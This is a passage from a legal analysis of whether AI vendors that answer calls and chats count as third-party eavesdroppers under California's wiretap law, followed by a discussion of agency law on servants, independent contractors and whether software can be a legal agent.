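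The *Taylor* order also separates capability from intent. A plaintiff must show that the vendor intercepted the conversation deliberately, but not that it meant to use the conversation for its own purposes. A company that sells a call-answering service to other businesses will find it hard to deny that it intercepted calls deliberately. ConverseNow, for example, had custom-built its technology for Domino's phone system.

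Taylor also sued under section 632, which covers confidential conversations. ConverseNow argued that there is "no privacy or confidentiality interest in pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms." Judge Illston let that claim proceed too, because Taylor had also given her name, address and card number.

On November 17, 2025, the Southern District of California adopted the capability test in *Valencia v. Invoca*. Invoca's software allegedly recorded calls to a client company and used AI to detect particular phrases, classify the caller's mood, and turn the calls into dashboards, reports and searchable transcripts. The plaintiffs alleged that Invoca both could and did use the data for itself (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026, *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*).

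Farley and Saladrigas, lawyers at Holland & Knight, warn that plaintiffs' lawyers search vendors' marketing for statements about training, analytics and transcription. If a vendor advertises its clients, plaintiffs' lawyers also have a list of businesses to sue next. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Refuses To Dismiss Wiretapping Class Action* (2024) describes a ruling that allowed a claim to proceed against a company for aiding its AI software vendor, because the vendor was "more than a mere 'extension'" of the company.

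Marketing shows what a company wants buyers to believe, but it may exaggerate. A "self-learning system" might learn less from each call than its vendor advertises. When courts rely on public statements, a vendor that explains how it trains its models supplies the details that were missing in *Cody v. Ring*, so it may be easier to sue than one that explains nothing.

The same AI features can help a vendor under federal law. In January 2026, in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim that RingCentral had used AI to transcribe and analyze calls to dental clinics. The federal Wiretap Act exempts communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business, and the court considered AI analysis essential to RingCentral's service as an "AI-powered business communications platform." The plaintiff had not sued under any state's wiretap law.

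### Would the extension test have given the same results?

The capability test matters most when a vendor could use conversations for its own purposes but the plaintiffs do not allege that it has. In several of the AI cases where courts have applied the test, the plaintiffs alleged actual use, so their claims would probably have survived the extension test as well.

| Ruling | Did the plaintiffs allege that the vendor used the data for itself? | Would the claim have survived the extension test? |
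|---|---|---|
| *Turner v. Nuance* (May 2024) | Not clearly; the court inferred that Nuance could | Probably not |
| *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (July 2024) | Amazon's terms allowed it to | Probably |
| *Yockey v. Salesforce* (August 2024) | Yes, to train AI models | Yes |
| *Tate v. VITAS* (2025) | The court relied on possible use | Uncertain |
| *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025) | No | No |
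| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (August 2025) | Yes, to improve its system | Yes |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* (November 2025) | Yes | Yes |

The choice of test mattered most clearly in *Ambriz*, where Judge Lin rejected Google's argument that the plaintiffs had to allege training. It is less certain that the choice mattered in *Turner*, because the callers alleged that Nuance turned their voices into a product for its clients, and a sympathetic judge might have called that Nuance's own use. In *Gladstone*, the judge found that the plaintiff had adequately alleged that Amazon acted for its own purposes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Suit Advances Over Recorded Capital One Customer Calls* (2024).

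Judge Illston adopted the capability test in *Taylor*, but she also distinguished *Graham* because ConverseNow allegedly used the calls to improve its own product. She could probably have ruled against ConverseNow under either test. The capability test has therefore changed the result in fewer cases than the growing number that endorse it.

### When plaintiffs need more than allegations

The later history of the Salesforce case shows that a successful complaint can settle little. The plaintiffs wanted Chat's source code to find out how Salesforce intercepted and used their messages. Salesforce denied reading the chats and said its clients controlled the tool and the data. Judge Beeler, who had written *Graham*, refused the request in *Young v. Salesforce, Inc.* (2025), a ruling in the same case under a new lead plaintiff's name. She thought documents and testimony could explain the software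 with less burden on the company.

In September 2026 a judge refused to let the plaintiffs proceed as a class. The proposed class representative had asked Rite Aid in the chat whether it had COVID tests. The judge found that her chat revealed no sensitive medical information about her, so she had no concrete privacy injury and lacked standing, the right to bring a claim in federal court (MLex's *Salesforce defeats US class certification in Rite Aid chat privacy suit*, 2026). Neither ruling decided whether Salesforce had trained AI models on the chats.

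Lack of standing also led a Northern District of California judge to dismiss the complaint in *Thele v. Google* in July 2026. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had turned on features of Gemini, its AI assistant, in its email, chat and video services without users' knowledge. They said Gemini could access sensitive information but did not identify any that it had accessed. They have since amended the complaint. A vendor's capability may thus make it a third party under California law even if the plaintiff lacks the concrete injury that a federal court requires.

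Plaintiffs must also prove that someone read, or tried to read, their messages in transit, a requirement that helped defeat the suit against Converse. Inside Class Actions' *California Court Dismisses Wiretapping Claims Regarding Retailers Website Chat Feature* (2026) reports that California state judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled for the retailer Beyond Yoga because the plaintiff had no such evidence.

This requirement may be easier to meet with an AI agent than with ordinary chat software, because an AI agent must process a caller's words during the call to answer. In *Ambriz*, Judge Lin found it plausible that Google was reading calls in transit because its product allegedly transcribed them and identified what callers wanted in real time. At trial, a vendor could still argue that a machine's processing is not "reading" by the company.

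### The suits against SoundHound, Granola and Otter.ai

Newer complaints specifically allege that the vendor trains on conversations. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, the suit over a phone call to Chipotle, the plaintiff quotes SoundHound's privacy policy on using conversations to improve its services and sharing some information with data partners. She cites this as evidence that SoundHound is more than an extension of the restaurant. If a court accepts her allegations, she should satisfy both the capability test and the extension test.

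She sued in state court and relied only on state law. Bleicher and Landis think she did so to keep the case in state court, where standing rules can be looser. An appeal could also let California's own appellate judges rule on how section 631 applies to AI vendors.

*Chamberlain v. Granola*, in the Northern District of California, concerns a product that takes notes in meetings. Some competing products join a video call as a visible participant. Granola allegedly captures sound from the user's microphone and speakers instead, and advertises that nobody else will know it is there. It offers ways to notify other participants, but the user has to turn them on. The plaintiff also alleges that on some subscription plans Granola uses anonymized meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. Participants without an account cannot opt out.

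If Granola only kept notes for its user, it would resemble the recorder that Ulrich attached to his phone. The alleged training makes it look more like a company listening for itself. Under the reasoning in *Ambriz*, that might be true even if a customer opted out of training. Google needed its client's permission to use the data in that case, but Judge Lin still found that it plausibly had the capability to use it.

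Training is also central to the litigation against Otter.ai, which sells an AI transcription tool. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes claims that the company trained the tool on users' conversations. As of December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether SoundHound, Granola or Otter.ai is a third party, and the accounts of what they do with people's conversations remain allegations.

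## What are the objections to the capability test, and how far does it reach?

In April 2025, two years after *Javier*, Judge Breyer ruled on ActiveProspect's recording software again in the Northern District of California case *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.* This time he had evidence about how the product worked. Several people had asked for a life insurance quote on Prudential's website and answered questions about their families and medical history while the software recorded them. Judge Breyer decided that a jury could find ActiveProspect to be a third party under the capability test. He still ruled for the companies because there was no evidence that anyone had read the visitors' answers in transit.

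### Does the test cover every company that stores data?

Almost any company that hosts data for others could misuse it, so ordinary software suppliers might count as eavesdroppers under the capability test. ActiveProspect argued that technical limits kept it from using its recordings for its own purposes. It could not find a visitor's recording without a web address it had sent to the client. It kept a list of those addresses, but no index linking them to websites or recordings, and it could not retrieve recordings in bulk.

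Judge Breyer was not persuaded, because a few ActiveProspect employees had "superuser" accounts that let them log in to a client's account and watch the recordings, which they did to fix technical problems. He thought this access left a real dispute about whether the company could use the data for its own purposes.

The objection has some merit, because many hosted services have support staff with similar access. Access to recordings also doesn't make every use of them practical. An employee who can open one recording at a time could misuse it, but could not easily train an AI model on millions of them.

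Some vendors fall outside the test. Judge Breyer distinguished the trial court's ruling in a suit over the chat feature on Converse's website, where Salesforce was the vendor. Salesforce stored the chat transcripts, but they could be read only through Converse's password-protected dashboard (Maatman, Donoho and Garippo, *Ninth Circuit Affirms Summary Judgment For Defendant On CIPA Claim*). Converse's expert said Salesforce might see them only if Converse asked for technical help (Mayer Brown, *CIPA Claims Stumble at Summary Judgment*, 2025). ActiveProspect's staff also looked at recordings only when a client asked, but that limit was company policy, and they could have logged in without a request.

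A vendor can therefore protect itself by giving up its own access, for instance by encrypting stored data with a key that only the client holds. This is harder for the vendor of an AI agent that answers the phone. The agent has to process a caller's words to reply, so a vendor that runs it on its own servers handles the conversation in readable form. The vendor could still delete each call when it ends.

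### What if a contract forbids other uses?

"Capable" could mean that a vendor's systems and staff are able to put the data from a conversation to another use (technical capability) or that its contracts allow that use (legal permission). Courts applying the capability test have generally meant technical capability.

ActiveProspect's license agreement with Assurance, the Prudential subsidiary that helped run the form, barred ActiveProspect from using the data for its own purposes. Judge Breyer held that this showed only the company's policy, which was "irrelevant" to what it was capable of doing. Judge Lin had taken a similar approach in *Ambriz*, where Google needed its clients' permission to use their calls.

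Contracts are still useful evidence, but mostly for the plaintiff. A judge can infer that a vendor is able to train on calls if its terms allow it to, as Amazon's did in *Gladstone*, but terms that forbid training don't show that the vendor is unable to do it.

The capability test may be unfair to careful companies. Suppose a restaurant negotiates a ban on training with its call recordings, and its vendor obeys it. If the vendor's engineers can open the recordings, the vendor may still count as a third party, just as a competitor that trains on every call would. The ban then doesn't protect either company under section 631, which gives them one less reason to agree to it.

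A defender of the test can reply that the caller is not a party to the contract. She probably has not seen it, may be unable to enforce it, and will not be told if the companies change it. In *Ambriz*, the client alone could lift the restriction. A vendor's contracts may also be inconsistent. ActiveProspect's general terms of service reserved a right to use collected content that might identify people, although its agreement with Assurance was narrower.

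These are good reasons to distrust a restriction that two companies can drop whenever they like. They are weaker reasons to distrust a ban that the vendor has promised publicly and that outside auditors check. A court could treat such a ban as part of how the system works without accepting every contract at face value.

### Does the test punish a risk instead of an act?

The capability test only determines whether the vendor is a third party. The plaintiff must still prove that the vendor deliberately read her message in transit, or tried to, without everyone's consent. So the test does not make a company liable merely for something it might do, which would seem harsh under a criminal statute like section 631. In *Torres*, Judge Breyer looked at what ActiveProspect could do when he considered whether it was a third party, but only at what it had done when he considered whether it had read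 anything.

This reply works well for software that only records, but it is less convincing for an AI agent, which has to interpret a caller's words during the call. If that processing counts as reading, the vendor reads every call it handles, and its status as a third party may decide the case. Two vendors could then process calls in the same way, and only the one whose staff could reuse the recordings would be breaking the law.

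A supporter of the test would say that the wrongful act is still listening in secretly, and that capability only helps a court decide which listeners are outsiders. That answer fits *Ribas*, where the violation was complete once Clark had listened. But vendors may still owe $5,000 per call because they were able to use the data in ways they never did.

### What counts as reading in transit?

ActiveProspect's software captured clicks, mouse movements and keystrokes as separate events, stored them, and later reassembled them into a replay of the visit. The replay was a mechanical list of what the visitor did. Judge Breyer held that reading a message requires an attempt to understand what it means, and that the software had made no such attempt.

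The plaintiffs pointed out that the software recognized email addresses and phone numbers and converted them into codes before sending them to the server. Judge Breyer replied that it did so by following fixed rules, without understanding the values. The plaintiffs also compared ActiveProspect's employees to Clark, because some had testified for clients about what the replays contained. But there was no evidence that any employee had seen a visitor's answers before they were stored, and a participant in a conversation may show its own recording to someone else.

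The plaintiffs warned that if section 631 covers only what someone reads in transit, it might never apply online, where messages arrive almost instantly. Judge Breyer gave two examples of claims that had survived. One alleged that Facebook copied people's browsing data as they browsed and compiled it into profiles, and the other alleged that Google scanned Gmail messages in transit to choose advertisements.

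The Converse suit failed on appeal for a similar reason. Nora Gutierrez, who had used the chat feature, argued that Salesforce might have read her messages. Her evidence included a spreadsheet that allegedly showed logins from Salesforce accounts. In *Gutierrez v. Converse Inc.* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that this showed "at best" that Salesforce could read messages, which was not enough. According to Maatman and colleagues, the trial court had relied on expert evidence that the messages were encrypted and split into packets, which made it "virtually impossible" to learn their contents in transit.

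In October 2025 Judge Chhabria, who had ruled against NaviStone in 2019, decided the Northern District of California's *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center LLC* (2025). The center, which treats eating disorders, had a website that used the Meta Pixel, code that sends Meta information about visits. He ruled for the center because Meta had not read the information in transit, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Narrows CIPA In Transit Liability* (2025). He began his order by complaining that "the language of CIPA is a total mess," and he urged the legislature to modernize it.

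Judge Chhabria also interpreted the words about reading in transit using the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor. Vendors could make the same argument against the capability test, because section 631 does not define a third party and the extension test would make fewer companies liable. The California Supreme Court's broad reading of section 631 in *Ribas* limits this argument.

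These rulings probably protect AI agents less than session replay software, since an AI agent interprets a call as it happens. The vendor could argue that the caller's words have already arrived, because no restaurant employee is waiting to hear them, but Judge Illston rejected a version of that argument in *Taylor*. Training a model on stored recordings weeks later would probably not count as reading the calls in transit under Judge Breyer's approach. A plaintiff would use the training to show that the vendor is a third party, and the live processing to show that it read the call in transit.

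### Concrete harm in federal court

The U.S. Supreme Court has held that a statutory violation alone is not the concrete injury a plaintiff needs for standing in federal court. The harm must resemble one that American courts have traditionally let people sue over, such as the public disclosure of private facts.

The Ninth Circuit's *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) applied this rule to session replay. Ashley Popa sued under Pennsylvania's wiretap law after browsing a pet supplies website that used Clarity, Microsoft's replay software. At most, Clarity had collected her shopping preferences and street name, since masking software hid her house number and zip code. The judges compared this to a store clerk watching which aisles shoppers visit. They found nothing "embarrassing, invasive, or otherwise private" in the data and upheld the dismissal.

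Judge Noel Wise took a similar view of an AI product in *Thele v. Google*, the suit over Gemini. The two plaintiffs failed to identify any data that Gemini had accessed and had not noticed any targeted advertisements or personalized suggestions based on their data, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026). The litigator Vivian Wen explains that Judge Wise also held that they could not seek an order against future harm, partly because they could switch the feature off.

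In *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, Aiello argues that *Ambriz* and *Popa* are incompatible. Courts applying the capability test consider what a technology could do with personal data, but standing depends on what it did. Aiello reasons that federal courts cannot enforce the test if capability is not a concrete injury.

This goes too far, because a plaintiff does not have to treat the vendor's capability as her injury. She can say that she was harmed when an outsider secretly listened to her call, and use the capability test only to show that the vendor was an outsider. Her standing would then depend largely on what she said. A caller who only asked about opening hours would have a harder time establishing standing than Taylor, who gave ConverseNow her address and card number. The Ninth Circuit suggested in *Popa* that tracking might be offensive if it involved sensitive medical or financial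 information, and it distinguished an earlier case in which cars had allegedly downloaded and permanently stored their owners' text messages.

Standing can also prevent a class action even if some members were harmed. On July 20, 2026, in *Lewis v. Magnite*, a federal court in Los Angeles relied on *Popa* in refusing to certify a class under CIPA, because it would have had to examine separately whether each person had suffered a concrete injury, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Without a class, a vendor might face one $5,000 claim instead of thousands of such claims.

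The constitutional rule in *Popa* binds only federal courts. Four days after the *Magnite* ruling, the California Court of Appeal revived a proposed class action in *Doe v. Adventist Health*. The patients alleged that a hospital system's websites had sent their information to Meta and Google. The court held that whether the data included the contents of communications could be answered for the patients as a group (Horvitz & Levy's *Class certification warranted for hospital's alleged use of tracking-pixel software* (2026)). Vendors may therefore prefer to defend these suits in federal court.

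### The federal Wiretap Act

The third-party question matters less under the federal Wiretap Act, because one participant's consent is usually enough. Even if ConverseNow is a separate party with its own uses for the recordings, it could normally rely on consent from Domino's.

Both laws exempt participants in a communication. In October 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected federal and California claims against Gen Digital, which makes a security extension for web browsers. Users said the extension had intercepted their communications with search engines, but they had not adequately alleged that Gen Digital was an outsider to those communications (Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Wiretap Claims Based on Party Exception* (2025)). The vendor of an AI agent that runs in a user's browser might raise the same defense.

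Under the crime-tort exception, consent is no defense if someone intercepts a conversation "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act." A tort is a civil wrong, such as an invasion of privacy. The plaintiff must show a wrong beyond the interception itself, because otherwise the exception would cancel the consent rule. The exception would clearly apply to a vendor that recorded callers to blackmail them. It probably would not apply to one that recorded them to improve its speech recognition, unless the plaintiff could show that this use was unlawful and was the reason for the recording. Training on patients' calls in violation of a medical privacy law would be a harder case.

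The Act's exception for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business protected RingCentral in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, but it may not protect every AI vendor. RingCentral supplied the phone service that patients used to talk to dental clinics. A company like ConverseNow, which answers calls for a restaurant, may not count as a communications provider.

### What SB 690 changed

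Judge Chhabria had asked the legislature to clarify how CIPA applies to websites. Lawmakers responded with SB 690, which ended private pen-register suits over websites and apps but did not change section 631, the provision he was interpreting. According to *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories* (Pan, Kiefer and Landis, 2026), the change also defeats pen-register claims filed after January 1, 2025. The conduct remains illegal, and WilmerHale notes that California's attorney general can still prosecute it.

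In 2025, the legislature had also discussed changing section 631, but the effort stalled. When Governor Newsom signed SB 690, he wrote that CIPA contains other old provisions that are "susceptible to abuse by overly aggressive litigants." Pan and colleagues take this as a clear reference to the wiretapping provision.

For now the bill may lead to more disputes about vendors. Pan and colleagues report that plaintiffs' lawyers are already turning to section 631 and the federal Wiretap Act. They expect some of these lawyers to rewrite pending pen-register claims as wiretapping claims against outside vendors, although wiretapping claims are harder to plead.

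### No appellate court has chosen a test

As of December 2026, neither the Ninth Circuit nor a California appellate court appears to have published a decision choosing among the extension, capability and separate-entity tests. The Ninth Circuit's rulings for Papa John's, Converse and Gen Digital are unpublished, and none resolves the disagreement. *Popa* is published, but it concerns standing in a case under Pennsylvania law.

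In *Gutierrez*, Judge Jay Bybee wrote separately to argue that the tapping clause of section 631 does not cover the internet at all. He observed that legislators in 1967 could not have imagined a smartphone. He also suggested that plaintiffs prefer CIPA to California's newer consumer privacy law because it offers $5,000 per violation instead of $750. His argument does not extend to the reading clause, on which most suits over websites depend. In a December 2025 case against the amusement park company Six Flags, another federal judge, Consuelo Marshall, held that the reading clause applies to internet communications (Crowell's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* (2026)).

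Judge Bybee's criticism also does little to help a vendor whose AI agent answers phone calls. In his view, the legislature was targeting the wiretapping of telephone calls. Taylor's call to Domino's is much closer to that than a visitor's clicks on a shopping website are, even though the listener was software.

In *Doe v. Adventist Health*, the California Court of Appeal addressed CIPA and online technologies in an appeal about whether patients could sue as a class. The court adopted the federal definition of a communication's "contents." It also considered a separate medical privacy law that requires someone to have viewed or accessed the information, but left for a later stage of the case whether processing by an algorithm counts as viewing (Horvitz & Levy). The answer could influence how judges decide whether an AI agent "reads" a call.

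Until a higher court rules, federal trial judges can keep choosing different tests for the same kind of vendor. A Ninth Circuit decision would bind the federal trial courts in California but not the state's own courts. Only the California Supreme Court can settle the meaning of section 631 for both federal and state courts.

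## How does agency law tell a servant from an independent contractor?

An employer is liable for wrongs its servants commit at work, but usually not for those of an independent contractor. A court deciding who pays for an AI agent's false assurance about a sauce would probably start from this rule for human workers.

Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* explains the difference with two people who work in a store. The owner sets the clerk's hours and pay and tells him how to do his job. An electrician who comes to fix the lights sets his own hours and fee, brings his own tools and works as he sees fit. If the clerk carelessly knocks a shelf onto a customer, she can sue both him and the owner, but if the electrician drops a lamp on her, she can normally sue only the electrician. In both cases she must prove that the worker was at fault, because the owner's vicarious liability depends on the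 worker's own liability.

### Why control matters

Agency law lets people act through others. According to Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law*, it also ensures that they do not escape liability for their choices by doing so. This principle explains why the store owner is liable for the clerk, but it seems to apply to the electrician too, since he also works for the owner's benefit.

The employer's control over the work explains why the law treats servants and independent contractors differently. The California Supreme Court wrote in *S. G. Borello & Sons, Inc. v. Department of Industrial Relations* (1989) that the distinction arose to limit vicarious liability. Courts focused on the employer's right to control the details of the work because it helped show whether the employer ought to be liable. An owner can prevent a dangerous stack by telling a clerk how to stack shelves, but one who knows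 nothing about wiring can do little to make an electrician careful. The electrician can insure himself and include the cost in his fee.

Under this rule, a business that supervises its workers closely may take on more liability than one that leaves them alone, even though supervision probably prevents accidents. The law reduces this problem by treating a right to control the work as control, even if the employer never uses it.

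### The right to control

The right-to-control standard for servants comes from section 7.07(3) of the American Law Institute's current Restatement, which refers to control over the "manner and means" of the work. The institute's *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958) referred to control over the worker's "physical conduct." The newer wording is easier to apply to someone like a receptionist, whose work is mostly talking. Pay is not essential, so a volunteer can be a servant.

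Every principal has some control over a legal agent. A client can tell her lawyer to refuse a settlement, but she does not direct how he questions a witness, so he is her legal agent but not her servant. Courts do not always distinguish these two degrees of control. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction, defines any legal agent as someone whose manner and means of work another person controls or has the right to control. This is nearly the Restatement's definition of an employee, so a jury that took it literally might conclude that the lawyer is not a legal agent.

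### Two ways to answer a restaurant's phone

Contracts often leave it unclear who may control the details of the work, or the parties don't follow the terms in practice. Section 220(2) of the 1958 Restatement therefore lists ten factors for a court to consider.

Suppose a restaurant employs a receptionist to take phone orders during the day and pays an outside answering service to take them at night. The table sorts the ten factors into five groups and applies them to both.

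| Group | What the court asks | Receptionist | Answering service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | How much control over details does the agreement give the hirer? Do people in this occupation usually work under direction or as unsupervised specialists? | The manager can tell her what to say and how to say it | The restaurant sends a menu and some instructions, and the service supervises its own operators |
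| Skill and tools | How much skill does the work require? Who supplies the tools and the workplace? | Moderate skill; the restaurant's desk and phone | Moderate skill; its own office, phones and software |
| Length and pay | How long does the job last? Does the hirer pay by time or by the job? | Indefinitely; hourly wage | A renewable contract; a fee for each call |
| Whose business | Does the worker have a distinct occupation or business? Is the work part of the hirer's regular business? Is the hirer in business at all? | She has no business of her own; taking orders is part of the restaurant's | It serves many clients, but taking orders is still part of the restaurant's business |
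| Belief | Do the parties think they are creating an employment relationship? | Yes | No |

The receptionist is clearly a servant. The answering service is probably an independent contractor, mainly because it supervises its own operators, uses its own equipment and sells the same service to other businesses. But the two hardly differ on some factors, since their work takes similar skill and both take orders for a restaurant that could not do business without them. If the service has answered the phone for ten years, that also makes it look more like a servant.

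California judges treat the right to control as the most important factor and consider how the others fit together, rather than simply counting them. If the restaurant wrote every sentence the operators say, listened to their calls and could remove any operator at once, the answering service would look much more like a servant, whatever the contract called it.

The night operators are presumably servants of the answering service. If one of them gives a caller wrong information about an allergy, the service is vicariously liable. The caller therefore still has a company to sue if the service is classified as a contractor, although a small answering service might have less money than the restaurant.

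### California's cucumber pickers

The *Borello* case shows that a worker can be an employee even if no one supervises the work. In 1985 a California official penalized a grower in Gilroy for failing to insure 50 migrant cucumber harvesters against injuries at work. The grower replied that they were independent contractors, and that the head of each family had signed a "share farmer" agreement saying so. The families chose their own hours, brought their own tools, worked without a supervisor in the field and received half the proceeds from the cucumbers they picked.

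The California Supreme Court nevertheless held that the harvesters were employees. The grower owned the land, chose and planted the crop, and took it to the buyer. The judges thought there was only one correct way to pick cucumbers, and that a share of the proceeds gave the families a reason to do it well. They concluded that the grower kept "all necessary control" without giving orders. They wrote that a business cannot avoid its legal obligations by dividing production into small steps and then denying control over one of them.

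The court used most of the factors in section 220 and added that a right to fire a worker without cause is strong evidence of employment. It also approved a list from cases in other jurisdictions. Besides control, that list asks whether workers:

- can make a profit or loss through their own management;
- invest in equipment or hire helpers;
- need a special skill;
- have a lasting relationship with the hirer; and
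- do work that is integral to the hirer's business.

Justice Marcus Kaufman dissented, arguing that the families were entrepreneurs. He pointed to testimony that the work took considerable skill, and that a family could lose a fifth of its cucumbers by letting the vines grow where people walked. The grower had testified that he could not dismiss the families during the harvest, and they would earn nothing if the crop failed.

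He has a point, since the grower seems to have given up any right to tell the families how to pick. The majority's answer depends partly on the purpose of workers' compensation, which is to make businesses bear the cost of injuries to the people who work for them. The majority said the common law distinction has a substantially different purpose, which is to determine when an employer must pay for injuries its workers cause. If a harvester had carelessly injured a passerby, a court might have given more weight to the grower's lack of control.

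### The ABC test

California later adopted a stricter test for some employment laws. The delivery company Dynamex treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it reclassified them all as independent contractors to save money. The drivers had to provide their own vehicles and pay for fuel. They could reject deliveries, but Dynamex set the prices its customers paid and could end a driver's contract on three days' notice.

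In the California Supreme Court's *Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2018), the judges adopted the "ABC test" for state rules on minimum wages, working hours and breaks. A worker counts as an employee unless the hiring business proves all three of these conditions:

- **A:** The worker is free from the business's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
- **B:** The work is outside the usual course of the hiring business.
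- **C:** The worker customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

Working alone is not enough to meet condition A. The court cited a Vermont case about people who knitted children's clothes at home on their own schedule. The clothing company still controlled their work because it supplied the yarn and the patterns.

Condition B separates a plumber who fixes a leak in a store from a decorator who regularly works on a bakery's custom cakes, because only the decorator's work is part of the hiring company's usual business.

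Condition C requires that the worker has actually chosen to go into business, for instance by forming a company, advertising or offering services to the public. A hirer cannot satisfy it just by allowing the worker to take other clients.

The court preferred this test because weighing many factors makes results hard for workers and businesses to predict and lets a business avoid its responsibilities by adjusting a few working conditions.

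The answering service would easily meet condition C, because it sells its services to many clients. It might fail condition B, because taking orders is part of a restaurant's usual business. But according to CalChamber, the state's labor law makes an exception for genuine contracts between two businesses, so the *Borello* test might apply instead of these conditions.

The right to control the work remains the main standard for vicarious liability when an AI agent or a human worker injures a customer. California's ABC test does not govern these claims. The legislature wrote the test into law in 2019, according to the California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5*. Under California's *Labor Code section 2775*, it applies to that code, the Unemployment Insurance Code and the state's wage orders, and an injured customer's claim against an employer rests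 on none of these.

Condition C and wiretap law both depend on whether someone is independent of the business that hired them, but they define independence differently. A plumber who runs his own business is independent in the sense of Condition C, but not in the sense of wiretap law if he has no use for what he overhears in a customer's kitchen.

### When a hirer pays for a contractor's mistake

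In *Frankle v. Twedt* (1951), the Minnesota Supreme Court said that a principal is not vicariously liable for the negligence of a legal agent who is an independent contractor, "with certain limited exceptions." Two of the main exceptions concern the kind of duty or work involved.

Some duties are non-delegable, meaning a person can hire someone else to do the work but remains liable if it is done carelessly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a driver whose brakes failed and caused a collision. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes badly about three months earlier. The driver was liable even though she had no reason to suspect a problem, because the law required her to keep her brakes in working order.

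A hirer may also be liable when a contractor does inherently dangerous work, such as demolishing a building with explosives, without proper precautions. The exception covers the special risks of the work, so it normally would not make the hirer liable if the contractor's driver ran a red light on the way to the site.

A hirer who carelessly chooses a contractor can also be liable, but for the hirer's own fault. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) calls this negligent selection and distinguishes it from negligent supervision, in which a principal fails to monitor a legal agent with reasonable care. The injured person must show that the hirer's carelessness contributed to the harm, which is harder than proving that a servant made a mistake at work.

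For phone orders, careless selection is probably the most useful of these exceptions. Answering a phone is not inherently dangerous, and a caller who relied on a non-delegable duty would need a statute or court decision that imposes one on restaurants. But if the restaurant kept using an answering service that had repeatedly given customers wrong information about allergies, the caller could argue that the restaurant itself was careless, without having to prove that the service was a servant.

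### Control of the work and use of the conversation

None of the ten factors concerns what workers could do with the information they learn on the job. By contrast, wiretap law's capability test depends on whether a vendor could use a conversation for its own purposes. A company can fully control how someone works but be unable to control what that person might later do with what they heard.

Agency law does restrict a legal agent's use of information, but for a different reason. Section 8.05 of the current Restatement forbids a legal agent to use the principal's property or confidential information for the legal agent's own purposes or someone else's. A servant who breaks this rule does not become a contractor. If the receptionist copies the restaurant's customer list to start a competing business, she is disloyal but still a servant.

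A legal agent owes this duty to the principal, who can consent to the use under section 8.06 if the legal agent acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses the important facts. A restaurant could therefore allow its answering service to analyze customers' orders for the service's own purposes. With that permission, the service would not breach its duty to the restaurant, but the permission would not count as the caller's consent under section 631.

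A servant can also count as a second listener on a call, as the California Court of Appeal's *Kight v. CashCall, Inc.* (2011) shows. CashCall, a consumer lender, had supervisors listen in on 547 calls between its employees and borrowers to check that employees followed company policy and debt collection law. Some borrowers sued under section 632, which forbids eavesdropping on confidential conversations with an electronic device. The trial court accepted CashCall's argument that there was no third party on the line, because a company and its employees are legally a single unit.

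The appeal court reversed. It accepted that agency law and many claims for civil wrongs generally treat a company and its employees as one person, but it did not think this mattered to a borrower who wanted to know who was listening. The supervisors' legitimate business purpose made no difference either. The ruling did not establish that CashCall had broken the law, since the borrowers still had to prove that their calls were confidential. In a second *Kight v. CashCall* decision (2014), the court upheld an order preventing the borrowers from proceeding as a class.

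*Kight* concerned section 632, but the Supreme Court of California had suggested the same result under section 631 in *Ribas*, where it gave the example of a secretary who secretly transcribes a call for her employer. The capability test would probably also treat the supervisors and the secretary as third parties because, unlike a tape recorder, they can remember what they hear and use it for themselves, however closely their employer controls them.

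The receptionist differs from a supervisor who silently joins the call because she takes part in the conversation and the caller knows she is there. Both are servants, and the restaurant would be liable for either one's mistakes at work.

An independent contractor can be a participant. In *People v. Wilson*, a 1971 California Court of Appeal decision, Edward Wilson had hired a telephone answering service in August 1967. He had no phone line of his own, so he gave people a number that belonged to the service. Its employees wrote each message on a slip, passed the message on when Wilson phoned or visited, and kept the slip. Most of the messages came from Tijuana, Mexico, and many seemed to tell him when to pick up merchandise. A narcotics agent apparently obtained the slips from the service without a warrant, and Wilson was convicted of conspiring to transport marijuana.

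Wilson argued that the service had violated section 631 by disclosing his messages. The court disagreed, because the callers had addressed their messages to the service and everyone had consented to its receiving them. The service was a party to the calls even though it was a separate business that kept records and gave them to the police, which Wilson had not hired it to do.

*Wilson* offers limited support to a vendor that answers another company's phone. The callers in *Wilson* dialed the answering service's own number, whereas Eliza Taylor phoned Domino's and did not know that ConverseNow had taken the call. The complaint also came from the client, who knew about the service, rather than from a caller who did not. The court decided *Wilson* fourteen years before *Ribas* and did not consider whether the service could use the messages for its own purposes.

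## Can an AI system be a legal agent, and if so, whose?

The answering service that took Edward Wilson's messages was a business run by people. It could agree to act for him, and he could sue it if it lost a message. An AI agent that answers a restaurant's phone does similar work, but it cannot make an agreement of its own or pay damages. Courts have to decide whether to attribute what the agent says to the restaurant, to the vendor that runs the agent, or only to the software.

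### The orthodox answer

In American law, software cannot be a legal agent. The current Restatement takes this position in comment e to section 1.04, which Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*: "computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Under this rule, a business that sells through an AI agent makes each sale itself, just as a shop does when it sells drinks through a vending machine.

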